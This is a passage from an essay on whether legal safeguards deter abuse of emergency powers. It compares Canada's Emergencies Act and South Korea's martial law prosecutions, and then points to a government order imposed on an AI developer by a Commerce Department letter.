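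Canada is no better as a test of whether safeguards deter abuse. Its Emergencies Act went unused for 34 years before the government first invoked it in 2022, so a few more years without use are weak evidence of deterrence.

South Korea had tried to deter its presidents with much more than a court ruling. In 1996 its courts convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, over a military takeover in which martial law was central, though both received pardons the following year. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law anyway, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office 122 days later. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison.

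The earlier convictions may have had more effect on the people below the president. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Some of them may have feared prosecution. An abusive order against an AI developer would give fewer people the chance to hold back, because it doesn't need soldiers. The government imposed the June order through a letter from the Commerce Department, and the company obeyed it.
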